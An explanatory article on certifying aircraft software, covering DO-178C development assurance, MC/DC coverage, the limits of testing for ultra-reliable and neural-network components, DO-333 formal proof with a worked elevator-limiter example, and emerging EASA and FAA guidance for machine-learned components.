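# Testing and proof in the certification of machine-learned aircraft components

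## How aircraft software is approved, and why learned components do not fit

In aircraft certification, a public body decides whether an aircraft design is safe enough to enter service. This certification authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. The company seeking approval, called the applicant, must supply the evidence. For software, most of that evidence has come from tests, in which engineers run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with what its requirements specify. A test shows only how the program behaves on the inputs tried. Formal verification, a mathematical analysis, can show that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated range, but only if engineers can write that property down exactly.

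Learned components have made the choice between testing and proof pressing. These components, usually neural networks, get their behaviour from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Manufacturers want to use them for tasks such as finding a runway in a camera image or choosing a manoeuvre to avoid a collision. The rules for airborne software were designed for handwritten programs, and some of their central checks provide less assurance when applied to a neural network.

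### From the severity of a failure to the rigour of development

According to Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), certification begins when the authority consults the applicant and establishes which regulations apply to the new aircraft, along with any special conditions. The applicant then proposes a means of compliance, which is a method of showing that the design meets those regulations. The authority approves a whole aircraft or engine rather than software on its own, because the danger a program poses depends on what it controls.

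The safety analysis therefore starts from the functions of the aircraft. Engineers ask what would happen if a function were lost, if it worked incorrectly, or if a system did something unintended. Rushby notes that the last two are often more serious than losing the function. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance for large aeroplanes, sorts these failure conditions into five classes by the severity of their effects. More severe conditions must be rarer. The class also determines the software's development assurance level (DAL), which is how rigorously its developers must work.

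| Failure condition | Typical effect | Acceptable probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margins; serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margins; possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
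| Minor | Slight loss of safety margins | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E |

The probability is an average per flight hour. Engineers estimate how many times the condition will occur over the life of every aircraft of the type, then divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Rushby derives the figure of 10⁻⁹, one in a billion, from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which comes to about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten ways to cause a catastrophe, there are 100 such conditions. If each condition has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the fleet can expect about one catastrophe from all of them together in its entire life. Modern fleets are far larger and fly longer, but the figure has not changed. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable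 that failure is.

Engineers can measure how often pumps or relays wear out and combine the rates. Software does not wear out, but its faults are present from the first day, and it fails when an input triggers one of them. The FAA accepts that exhaustive tests can fully characterise the behaviour of simple systems. It concedes that such testing may be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can determine all their states, or impractical, because it would require too many tests. The applicant may then use development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation.

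### DO-178C, from requirements to coverage

The accepted form of development assurance for software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C, which the standards bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe wrote jointly. The series dates back to 1982 and the present version was completed in November 2011, according to *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA that reconstructs the unstated argument behind the standard. The FAA recognises DO-178C in *AC 20-115D*, and EASA does so in *AMC 20-115D*. Its guidance consists mainly of objectives that the applicant must show have been met. Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, counts 62 of them at DAL C, 69 at DAL B and 71 at DAL A. A supplement on formal methods, DO-333, allows a proof to replace some of the tests.

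Developers start with the aircraft's system requirements that concern the software and refine them into high-level requirements, which state what the program must do. They then derive a software architecture and low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. At DAL C and above, the applicant must also show that the architecture and low-level requirements are sound. Reviewers check each layer against the one above it and trace every item in both directions, to ensure that every requirement is implemented and that no code lacks a requirement.

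Testers then write test cases from the requirements, including cases with abnormal inputs, and run them on the executable program. Only afterwards do they measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code those tests exercised. The measure grows stricter with the DAL, as a small example shows. Take an aircraft with its landing gear up and this requirement: sound a horn if the aircraft is low and either the throttle is at idle or the flaps are in the landing position. A programmer writes it as one decision with three conditions:

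*if low and (idle or flaps) then sound the horn*

DAL C requires statement coverage, which means the tests execute every statement. One test in which the horn sounds is enough. DAL B requires decision coverage, which means the whole decision must be true in one test and false in another. DAL A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough to show this.

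| Test | Low | Idle | Flaps | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | sounds |
| 2 | no | yes | no | silent |
| 3 | yes | no | no | silent |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in height, tests 1 and 3 only in the throttle, and tests 3 and 4 only in the flaps. Suppose the programmer typed "and" where the requirement has "or". A tester could satisfy decision coverage with two tests that both have the throttle at idle and the flaps set, with the aircraft low in one and high in the other. The faulty program would pass both of those tests but fail test 1.

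Besides making tests thorough, MC/DC forces developers to write detailed requirements. Rushby points out that tests written from requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are nearly as detailed as the code. MC/DC also uncovers code that no requirement calls for, which might run and do something unintended. DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, did not state these purposes, and Rushby warned that an applicant's substitute method might serve one of them and miss the others.

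Meeting all 71 objectives does not establish a failure rate for a program. The standard gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its reason, which is that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The 10⁻⁹ that some tables, such as Rapita Systems', list next to DAL A is the target for the aircraft's failure condition, not a measured failure rate of the code.

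Going from DAL B to DAL A cuts the tolerable failure rate a hundredfold, while the developers meet two more objectives and have independent people carry out more of the checks. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should imply a lower failure rate. The answer he favours, which he credits to earlier work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, is that such evidence raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. If experts put the chance of imperfection at one in a thousand, and an imperfect version would fail at most once in a million hours, multiplying the two gives a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. The reasoning is sound, but the one-in-a-thousand figure is a judgement, and nobody has a settled way to derive it from a list of completed objectives.

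The safety record favours the standard. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error, though he gave part of the credit to the caution and long experience of a small industry. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 have since shown that meeting the specification does not ensure safety, because the flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor as its designers had specified. Holloway and Graydon likewise observe that the argument behind DO-178C relies on the system requirements and on a separate safety process. If the requirements are wrong, a program can satisfy them and still be dangerous.

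### Why coverage means little for a neural network

A neural network is an arithmetic formula arranged in layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum *z* through a simple function. In many networks that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which returns *z* if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, if a ReLU unit has weights 2 and −3 and bias 1, the inputs 1 and 0.5 give the sum 2 − 1.5 + 1 = 1.5, and the unit outputs 1.5. The inputs 0.5 and 1 give the sum 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, and the unit outputs 0.

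In a real network, a training program adjusts the weights until the outputs on a large set of examples come close to the desired ones. Monzon Diaz, in *Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation*, describes this as an inversion of normal practice, in which a programmer writes the rules that determine the software's behaviour. In machine learning, the rules are derived from data that specifies the desired behaviour.

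A network with three units is enough to show what this does to coverage. Let the input *x* run from 0 to 10, and let the output be

*y* = 10 × ReLU(*x* − 6) − 20 × ReLU(*x* − 6.1) + 10 × ReLU(*x* − 6.2).

Suppose *y* must stay at zero over the whole range, because any other value would set off a false alarm. A tester tries the eleven whole numbers from 0 to 10 and gets zero every time. At *x* = 7, for instance, the terms are 10 − 18 + 8. The program that computes the formula is a loop that multiplies and adds, and its only decision is whether *z* is negative. The inputs 3 and 7 alone send that decision both ways, so they execute every statement and satisfy decision coverage. They also satisfy MC/DC, since the decision has only one condition. The eleven tests also switch each of the three units on and off. Yet the output at *x* = 6.1 is 1, because the numbers in the formula produce a spike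 between 6 and 6.2. The code contains no mistake.

In a larger network, one input will usually leave some units on and others off, and a single run then covers all the code. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, also notes that one test case can yield 100 per cent coverage. The branches of a handwritten program roughly match the cases that its requirements distinguish, but the cases in a ReLU network are patterns of active and inactive units, each with its own linear formula. A network of 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ such patterns, about 10⁹⁰. Geometry rules out most of them, but structural coverage does not measure how many of the rest have been tested.

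MC/DC serves none of the purposes Rushby identified when it is applied to learned components. Almost any input reaches every branch, so the criterion can be met without thorough tests or detailed requirements. Unintended behaviour also leaves no unexecuted code to reveal it.

Learned components also lack traceability. In the horn example, a reviewer can match the word "or" in the code to the same word in the requirement. No weight in a trained network can be matched to part of a requirement in this way, because each weight affects the response to many inputs and works only in combination with the others. Bezzecchi and colleagues list this among the main obstacles to certification.

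Once training is over and the weights are fixed, though, the network is an ordinary deterministic program, as Monzon Diaz also notes. DO-178C works well enough for checking that the code on board computes the same formula that the designers trained. The gap is in showing that this formula does what the aircraft needs.

The industry set out the problem formally in 2021. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE, the engineering society that publishes many aerospace standards, produced a statement of concerns, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), also known as AIR6988. The committee went through the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware, and compared them with the way developers build machine-learning systems. The stated aim was to understand "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the concerns:

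- Existing standards do not deal with a specification that consists of data, or with the uncertainty that comes with it.
- The quality of the model depends on whether the training data are complete, correct and representative, and gaps can produce unintended behaviour.
- Conventional verification has trouble predicting or detecting that behaviour.
- Designers and users may be unable to explain an output.
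- Statistical measures of performance fit poorly with the deterministic systems around the component.

The spike in the three-unit network is a small example of the third concern. The committee concluded that the old methods do not give enough confidence by themselves, but it did not propose abandoning them. EASA's first AI roadmap, published in 2020, had already introduced the idea of "learning assurance", a set of activities aimed at the data, the training and the trained model.

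### How much testing would be enough

If code coverage means so little, an applicant might ignore the inside of the component and run it a very large number of times. Suppose that every test has the same chance *p* of revealing a failure, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, the component will pass 1,000 tests 37 per cent of the time, which proves little, but it will pass 3,000 only 5 per cent of the time. A tester who sees 3,000 clean results can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below one in a thousand.

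The general rule comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n*. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*. The same calculation applies to a failure rate per hour. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95 per cent confidence, the component must run for 3 × 10⁹ hours without failing, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running day and night would need 34 years, and if any copy failed in that time, the test would no longer support the rate at that confidence.

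Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, analyzed this problem at NASA and considered ways around it. One was the reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the failures testers have already found and repaired. They fitted such a model to data from an earlier experiment with six programs. For one program, the trend line reached the required failure rate after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing. For the other five, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. They also examined redundancy, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. Redundancy improves reliability only to the extent that the versions fail independently. An experiment with 27 versions and a million test inputs had already contradicted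 that assumption, and confirming it at very low failure rates would again take impossibly long tests.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning, which treats probability as a degree of belief. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some number of hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for as long again without failure. Even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of failure-free operation. This is a third of the figure above because even odds are a weaker requirement than 95 per cent confidence.

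Computers have become much faster since then, and a small neural network is quick to run. If a component makes one decision per second, it makes about 10¹³ decisions in 3 × 10⁹ hours, and a machine that evaluates a million per second can evaluate them all in four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that fast simulation has eased the purely statistical difficulty. The doubt then shifts to the simulator and the test oracle, the means of deciding whether each output was right. Successive decisions in one flight are also very similar, so 10¹³ of them provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent tests.

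Every figure so far also depends on test conditions matching those in operation. According to the 1993 paper, test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and reliability in one environment cannot be converted into reliability in another. The three-unit network's spike, near 6, takes up 2 per cent of the input range, so by the rule of three about 150 tests drawn evenly from the range would very probably hit it. But if the test generator seldom draws values near 6, and real flights often produce them, thousands of passed tests would not show that the network is reliable in flight. Learned components are especially exposed to this problem because developers often take the training data and the test data from the same collection, so anything missing from that collection is missing from the tests too.

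Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian analysis also implies that an applicant who can run only 1,000 hours of tests, but needs even odds of a million hours without failure, must practically believe the product will achieve this before testing begins. That belief needs grounds other than the tests, and they considered experience with similar products, a simple design, small changes from an earlier version, and mathematical proof. They thought proofs might eventually give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though in 1993 they knew of none that qualified. Their main reservation was that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

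## DO-333: when a proof may stand in for a test

DO-178B, the 1992 version of the software standard, mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative to the methods it described. Its objectives for the executable program referred to tests. An applicant who wanted to submit a proof instead had to persuade the certification authority, one project at a time, to give it credit, meaning to accept it as evidence for an objective. Airbus won such credit on the A380 airliner, but Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, reports that persuading the authorities was apparently "not a trivial matter". Users of the standard also complained to RTCA and EUROCAE about the lack of objective criteria for judging a formal methods project.

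Testing had meanwhile become very expensive. Moy and Ledinot's *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013) cites a NASA document that says projects can spend up to seven times more on verification than on other development work. It adds that many people in the industry doubted whether testing would be adequate for increasingly complex avionics. In 2005 the committee revising DO-178B decided to set up a subgroup on formal methods, whose members came from Airbus, Dassault Aviation, NASA, the FAA and EASA, among others. The subgroup's work led to DO-333, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), which is still the current edition. It follows DO-178C almost paragraph by paragraph and sets out what changes when an applicant replaces some tests with formal analysis. The applicant decides how much to prove, from a handful of properties to most of the verification objectives.

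### Three ways to prove something about a program

DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal analysis of a formal model. The model is a description in a notation whose grammar and meaning are mathematically exact, and source code can serve as the model. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, a paper by Brown, Delseny and other members of the subgroup, divides the analyses into deductive methods, model checking and abstract interpretation.

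In a deductive proof, an engineer writes a contract for each function. The contract has a precondition, which must be true when the function starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it ends. A tool then works backwards through the code from the postcondition. For example, if a statement adds 5 to a counter and the postcondition is that the counter is at most 100, the counter must be at most 95 before the addition. If the precondition limits it to at most 90, the proof is complete. Real functions produce many such conditions, and a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, tries to establish each one, sometimes with human help. The tool handles one function at a time. When a function calls another, the tool uses the called function's contract instead of its code.

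Model checking explores every state that a model can reach. Imagine a guidance computer with a left and a right channel, exactly one of which must be active, and a button that transfers control between them. If a press switches both channels in the same step, the model has only two reachable states, and the checker visits both and confirms the property. Now suppose instead that the active channel goes to standby at once and sends the other a message that arrives one step later. The checker finds a state in which both channels are on standby and prints the path to it, a single press of the button. Such a counterexample is often more useful to designers than a proof. The method is limited by the size of the model. Twenty on/off variables already allow about a million states, and the checker can run out of memory or time on a large model.

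Abstract interpretation calculates with sets of values instead of single ones. If a temperature *t* lies between −50 and 50 and the program divides by *t* + 60, the analyser adds 60 to both ends of the range, gets 10 to 110, and rules out division by zero for every temperature at once. If the divisor is instead *t* × *t* + 1, it is never less than 1. But a simple analyser multiplies the range by itself without recognising that both factors are the same number. It gets −2,500 to 2,500 for the product and warns that the divisor could be zero. The alarm is false, but it errs on the safe side. The computed range may be too wide, but it always includes every value the program can produce.

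### A limiter, tested and then proved

A small function, the limiter for an aircraft's elevator, illustrates what tests and proofs each do with the same code. The elevator can move between −20,000 and 20,000, measured in thousandths of a degree. Many times a second, the limiter receives the latest command and its own previous output. It must move the output towards the command by at most 500 per cycle, so that the elevator never jerks.

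*difference = command − previous*
*if difference > 500 then output = previous + 500*
*else if difference < −500 then output = previous − 500*
*else output = command*

The programmer stores the difference in a 16-bit variable, which can hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. A tester derives five cases from the requirement:

| Test | Previous | Command | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3,000 | 500 |
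| 2 | 0 | −3,000 | −500 |
| 3 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 0 | 20,000 | 500 |
| 5 | 0 | −20,000 | −500 |

Every output is correct. In the first three tests, each of the two decisions evaluates to both true and false, and each decision has only one condition, so the tests satisfy even MC/DC, the coverage criterion for DAL A.

For the proof, an engineer writes a contract. The precondition is that the command and the previous output both lie between −20,000 and 20,000. The postconditions are that the output differs from the previous one by at most 500 and stays within the interval between the previous output and the command. Before trying to prove either postcondition, the tool checks that every intermediate result fits into its variable. The proof fails because the difference between the command and the previous output can be anything from −40,000 to 40,000, which does not fit.

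The failure points to a real fault. If the elevator is at −20,000 and the command jumps to 20,000, the difference of 40,000 wraps round to −25,536. The program then takes the second branch and returns −20,500, which drives the elevator the wrong way and past its stop. No coverage criterion requires testing the two extremes together or running random tests. The first would have found this fault, and a hundred random tests spread evenly over the range very probably would have too, because about 3 per cent of all input pairs overflow.

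Once the programmer stores the difference in 32 bits, the proof goes through in three cases:

- If the difference is above 500, the output rises by exactly 500. The command is more than 500 away, so the output does not overshoot it.
- If the difference is below −500, the same reasoning applies downwards.
- Otherwise the output equals the command, which is at most 500 from the previous output.

The three cases cover all 1.6 billion pairs of inputs. The output lies between two numbers in the permitted range, so it is also in that range and satisfies the precondition when it becomes the previous output in the next cycle. The only remaining assumption is that the incoming command is in range, which another part of the system has to guarantee.

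### What the authority requires of a proof

The limiter proof would not yet earn credit. The applicant must first show that the notation is formal. The English phrase "towards the command", for instance, leaves open whether the output may overshoot, whereas the second postcondition rules it out. A prover also cannot check that the formal statement is faithful to the English one. DO-333 requires a review or analysis to show that the formal version is a conservative representation, meaning that whatever is true of the model is also true of the thing it represents.

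Leaving out a detail can break this condition, as Joyce shows with a power switch. Input *x* turns the power on, *y* can also turn it on, and *z* turns it off. An engineer who deletes *y* to simplify the model can prove that the power, once off, stays off until *x* arrives, which is false of the real switch. A conservative model without *y* would have to allow the power to come on at any moment, so it would support fewer conclusions, but all of them would be true.

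The method must also be sound, so that it never declares a property true when it may be false. This condition excludes some popular tools that find many bugs but can miss others. Engineers may still use them for debugging, but not for certification credit. The applicant must also describe and justify every assumption, such as the range of the command in the limiter. Joyce, who belonged to the drafting subgroup, was unsure what an applicant should give an authority as objective evidence of soundness, or how anyone would show that a formal model conservatively represents an informal document. Joyce saw these gaps as a result of the subgroup's decision to keep the text neutral between technologies.

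Nobody can check thousands of proof conditions by hand, so the authority also needs grounds for trusting the tool. A companion document, DO-330, covers tool qualification, which means showing that a tool does what the applicant relies on it to do. The rigour required depends on the damage an error in the tool could cause. A code generator can put an error into the aircraft, while a verification tool can only fail to detect one. DO-330 has five levels, from TQL-1 for code generators at DAL A down to TQL-5 for ordinary verification tools. A verification tool needs TQL-4 at DAL A and B if its results are used to justify cutting back another activity.

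Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that Airbus qualified three of its tools under the simpler rules of DO-178B by running each on a set of representative cases and checking the results. NASA later paid for simulated qualifications under DO-330, so that applicants and authorities could see what a complete file looks like. *DO 330 case studies RC* describes how Rockwell Collins simulated the qualification of the model checker Kind 2 between 2014 and 2016, and *DO 330 case studies KT* covers the model checker Java PathFinder and the static analyser CodeHawk.

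Confidence in a proof therefore rests partly on tests of the prover, even when the proof replaces tests of the code. One tool serves many projects, so its users have many chances to notice an error in it, and such an error endangers an aircraft only if it happens to hide a fault in the code. Deductive proofs have a further safeguard. Brown and colleagues point out that even when a proof is very hard to find, checking it automatically is usually trivial.

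The last condition is property preservation, which means the applicant must show that what was true of the source code remains true of the executable code. This is necessary because most proofs concern the source code, while the aircraft runs the executable code that a compiler produces. A compiler that reduced the limiter's difference to 16 bits again would bring back the old fault, even though the proof of the source code would still be valid.

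Tools that analyse the executable directly avoid this problem. For proofs of source code, Airbus examines the object code that the compiler generates, including the effects of the compiler's settings. Souyris and colleagues were also considering two stronger techniques. One is a certified compiler, whose developers prove once that its output always behaves as the source code does. The other is translation validation, in which a separate tool proves the equivalence after every compilation.

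Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, was more sceptical and wrote that no reasonable approach seemed able to show that a compiler preserves the meaning of programs in all cases. Moy, who manages SPARK, a language and toolset for proving Ada programs, at the software company AdaCore, proposed testing the compiled program instead. SPARK contracts can be compiled into the program as runtime checks. Engineers run the integration tests once with these checks and once without. If the compiler had distorted a function, its contract would very probably fail in the first run. If both runs give the same outputs, the checks have probably not disturbed the rest of the code. This is practical, but the link between the proof and the executable then depends on a sample of test runs.

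### What replaces structural coverage

A proof does not execute the code, so it has no structural coverage to measure. But the applicant still has to find any missing requirements and any code that no requirement calls for. DO-333 therefore replaces coverage measurement with four objectives, numbered 5 to 8 in its table FM.A-7.

Under the first, the applicant must show complete coverage of each requirement. A sound proof does this automatically, provided someone verifies its assumptions.

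The set of requirements must also be complete, and the limiter's contract is not. A function that always returned the previous output would satisfy both postconditions, although the elevator would never move. The engineer has to specify the output for every input, for instance by writing one requirement for differences above 500, another for those below −500 and a third for the rest. A tool can confirm that such cases cover every input without overlapping, but, as Moy and Ledinot acknowledge, it cannot find a requirement that nobody thought of. An applicant who cannot demonstrate completeness has to go back to structural coverage.

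The third objective is to detect unintended dataflow. The limiter's output should depend only on the command and the previous output. If the code also used the flap position, an analysis of which inputs influence which outputs would reveal this dependency.

The fourth is to find dead code, which is present by mistake and can never run, and deactivated code, which developers included on purpose but this aircraft does not use. DO-333 assigns this task to human review or non-formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot's reason, from the theory of computation, is that any tool that avoided a flood of false alarms would miss some cases and so be unsound.

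Joyce worried that without a good substitute for coverage analysis, an applicant might have to run almost as many tests as before, because formal methods were not commonly used to find unintended functions. Airbus reasonably answers that if the requirements are complete and the tool has proved all the code that can run, that code cannot do anything the requirements do not specify. That leaves only unreachable code, which reviewers look for by reading the source.

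The completeness objective is the hardest one for a learned component. A neural network's code is short, has simple dataflow and rarely contains anything unreachable. However, developers often train a network because they have examples but no rule that gives the required output for every input. An engineer can write such a rule for a limiter in three lines, but nobody can write one that covers every image a camera might take on the approach to a runway.

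### The tests that remain

Some testing remains necessary however much is proved. Brown and colleagues, describing the draft supplement, wrote that testing would always be mandatory and would remain the primary means of verifying the executable. One reason is that software runs on a particular computer, with its own timing, memory and connections to sensors and actuators. A proof relies on assumptions about these, and a test on the real equipment can show that an assumption is wrong.

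Souyris and colleagues give a second reason from experience at Airbus. For a new aircraft, and especially for its flight controls, engineers often develop the hardware and software almost from scratch at the same time. The huge test campaigns meant for the software also uncover hardware defects. If proofs replaced most of those tests, the hardware would take longer to mature.

The subgroup concluded that applicants could practically establish coverage of a software component by proof or by testing, but not by a combination. If an applicant proves nine of a component's ten requirements and tests the tenth, the proofs do not reduce the amount of code the tests must cover. The supplement allows a combined measure if researchers find one. Until then, applicants save most when they prove all of a component's requirements at one level.

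### Industrial experience

The best-documented uses of proof for certification credit began before DO-333 existed. Since 2002, Airbus has used a method called unit proof in place of some of the unit tests that check each small piece of code against its low-level requirements. During detailed design, engineers write these requirements as contracts. A programmer then writes the function in C. A tool called Caveat extracts the dataflow from the code, an engineer checks that dataflow against the design, and Caveat tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof replaced part of the testing of critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. Airbus states the high-level requirements informally, so it still verifies the integrated software by testing.

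Moy and Ledinot say that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, even including the analysis of object code, mainly because the tool can repeat the proofs automatically after a change, but they publish no figures for Airbus. Souyris and colleagues wrote in 2009 that no cost-effective technique could prove a whole avionics program against its functional requirements, and they were trying to extend unit proof to groups of functions that call one another.

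Abstract interpretation can deal with whole programs because it checks simpler properties. Airbus uses two such tools on executable code, aiT to compute an upper limit on a task's running time and Stackanalyzer to compute one on its stack memory. A third tool, Astrée, looks for run-time errors such as the overflow in the first version of the limiter. It analysed 500,000 lines of control software with almost no false alarms, after its developers had specialised it for such programs. These tools mostly replace or strengthen analyses that engineers used to do by hand, and Moy and Ledinot do not count them as alternatives to testing.

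Since 2004 a group at Dassault Aviation has experimented with proofs about the flight control software of Falcon business jets, in units of about 50,000 lines. The aim is to show robustness, meaning that the software keeps working correctly when inputs are abnormal. Engineers state a few hundred assertions, 90 per cent of which require a value to stay within a range. Abstract interpretation proves about 85 per cent of the assertions and deductive methods prove the rest.

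| | Checking by hand | Checking by proof |
|---|---|---|
| Initial set-up | none | about one person-month |
| Each release | about one person-month | largely automatic |

The first release therefore saves nothing, and each later one saves about a person-month. Ten releases would save nine person-months, provided that no major change to the algorithms forced the experts to revise the analysis. However, the proofs replaced human analysis. Dassault had judged tests of the internal assertions too costly and inconclusive, and had never run them. The figures thus show that proof can take less work than manual review, but not how it compares with testing. They also come from the industry itself, since the article's authors include staff of Dassault, Airbus and two tool companies.

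In 2012 NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce guidance on using the new supplement. Darren Cofer and Steven Miller of Rockwell Collins wrote the resulting report, *DO-333 Case Studies*, which appeared in 2014. Its three studies concern the same dual-channel flight guidance system, which compares the aircraft's state with the desired one and generates steering commands. One study uses theorem proving, another model checking and the third abstract interpretation, and each shows what evidence an applicant could submit for which objective. The report does not represent a complete certification effort, so it cannot show whether an authority would have accepted the whole package.

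Uptake was slow at first. Moy wrote in early 2017 that no certification project had yet acknowledged using DO-333, and blamed the lack of a consensus on how to apply it. Companies had no agreed way to fill in the new tables, though some had used proof for years. Lockheed Martin, for example, began using SPARK in 1997 for the control software of the C-130J transport aircraft.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS), a discussion group for users of these standards, described how to claim credit for executable code in *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020). The paper carries a notice that it is not official guidance. The most recent explanation is Pothon and Ochem's booklet *AdaCore Technologies for Airborne Software* (2025). Its chapter *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* works through a hypothetical project that uses formal analysis to claim a reduction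 in testing. The chapter illustrates how a vendor, AdaCore, would use the rules, and it adds no new evidence on cost or safety.

### Cost, expertise and wrong requirements

Formal requirements take longer to write than English ones, and Brown and colleagues concede that the initial effort may increase. They expect a project to recover that effort because writers have to settle questions they would otherwise leave until coding, when mistakes cost more to fix. The reports from Airbus and Dassault, which both maintain their software for decades, support the narrower claim that proof is worth the effort when engineers have to repeat the same check over many releases.

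Expertise is harder to buy. Dassault's initial analysis needed a specialist in static analysis and another person who knew the flight control model well. Afterwards the ordinary verification team could rerun and update the analysis by itself, and the company needed the specialist again only after major changes. Other firms took a long time to build such skills. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes two decades of trials at Rockwell Collins, which began with the microcode of its own processors and went on to flight control logic and cockpit displays. A small supplier without that experience depends more on the makers of its tools.

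The most serious objection is that code can be proved to meet a requirement that is itself wrong. Suppose the limiter's requirement allows 500 per cycle, but the elevator's actuator can safely follow only 300. The code meets its contract for all 1.6 billion input pairs, and the aircraft is still unsafe. Moy and Ledinot accept that errors in fielded systems tend to lie in the requirements, and that formal methods cannot ensure that software requirements capture what the aircraft needs to be safe. They reply that formal notation removes ambiguity and lets a tool detect contradictions. The tool would report a conflict if another requirement stated the limit of 300. If no document mentions the limit, engineers are more likely to discover it by running the software with a real actuator on a test rig.

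## What EASA, the FAA and the draft industry standard ask of learned components

Requirements for a learned component are harder to check than those for a limiter, because the training data are part of the specification. Authorities and industry have responded by listing new kinds of evidence about the data, the training and the trained model. None of these lists is binding yet, and no aviation regulation in Europe or the United States sets out what an applicant must show about a neural network in particular. An applicant still needs approval under the general airworthiness regulations, and DO-178C remains the accepted way to develop the code.

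EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), known as Concept Paper Issue 02, gives the most detailed list of objectives for learned components. EASA calls these a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. They can take effect in a single project if EASA cites them in a certification review item, a document that records how the agency and an applicant will deal with a novel feature. EASA has since published proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, and a draft of a broader concept paper, Proposed Issue 03. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE is writing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. The FAA has published a roadmap and settles the details with each applicant in an issue paper, the American counterpart of the certification review item.

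| Document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| General airworthiness regulations | Binding |
| DO-178C and DO-333 | Accepted means of compliance; an applicant may propose another |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) | Guidance that EASA can apply to individual projects |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed rules |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Draft guidance |
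| ED-324/ARP6983 | Unpublished draft standard |
| FAA roadmap (July 2024) | Strategy, with no requirements for applicants |
| FAA issue papers | Agreements on individual projects |

### From a V to a W

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. They work down the left side from the requirements of the aircraft to those of each system and program, then up the right side, testing each level against its requirements. EASA keeps this V and adds a second one for the work that turns data into a network, so the whole process forms a W.

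To illustrate the order of the steps, suppose a supplier wants a network that suggests the cruise altitude at which an aircraft will burn the least fuel, given its weight, the air temperature and the headwind. An existing program calculates this altitude accurately but too slowly for the onboard computer, so the supplier will train the network to approximate the program's results.

The supplier first writes the requirements and defines the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the network has to work. Here it might cover weights from 50 to 80 tonnes, temperatures within 20 °C of the standard value, and winds from 100 knots behind the aircraft to 100 knots ahead. If the aircraft can weigh 85 tonnes, the surrounding system needs another source of advice above 80 tonnes. EASA also asks for requirements to monitor the ODD in flight and detect inputs unlike the training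 data. Tests and proofs within the ODD give no assurance about inputs outside it, so the system has to detect when the aircraft has left the ODD.

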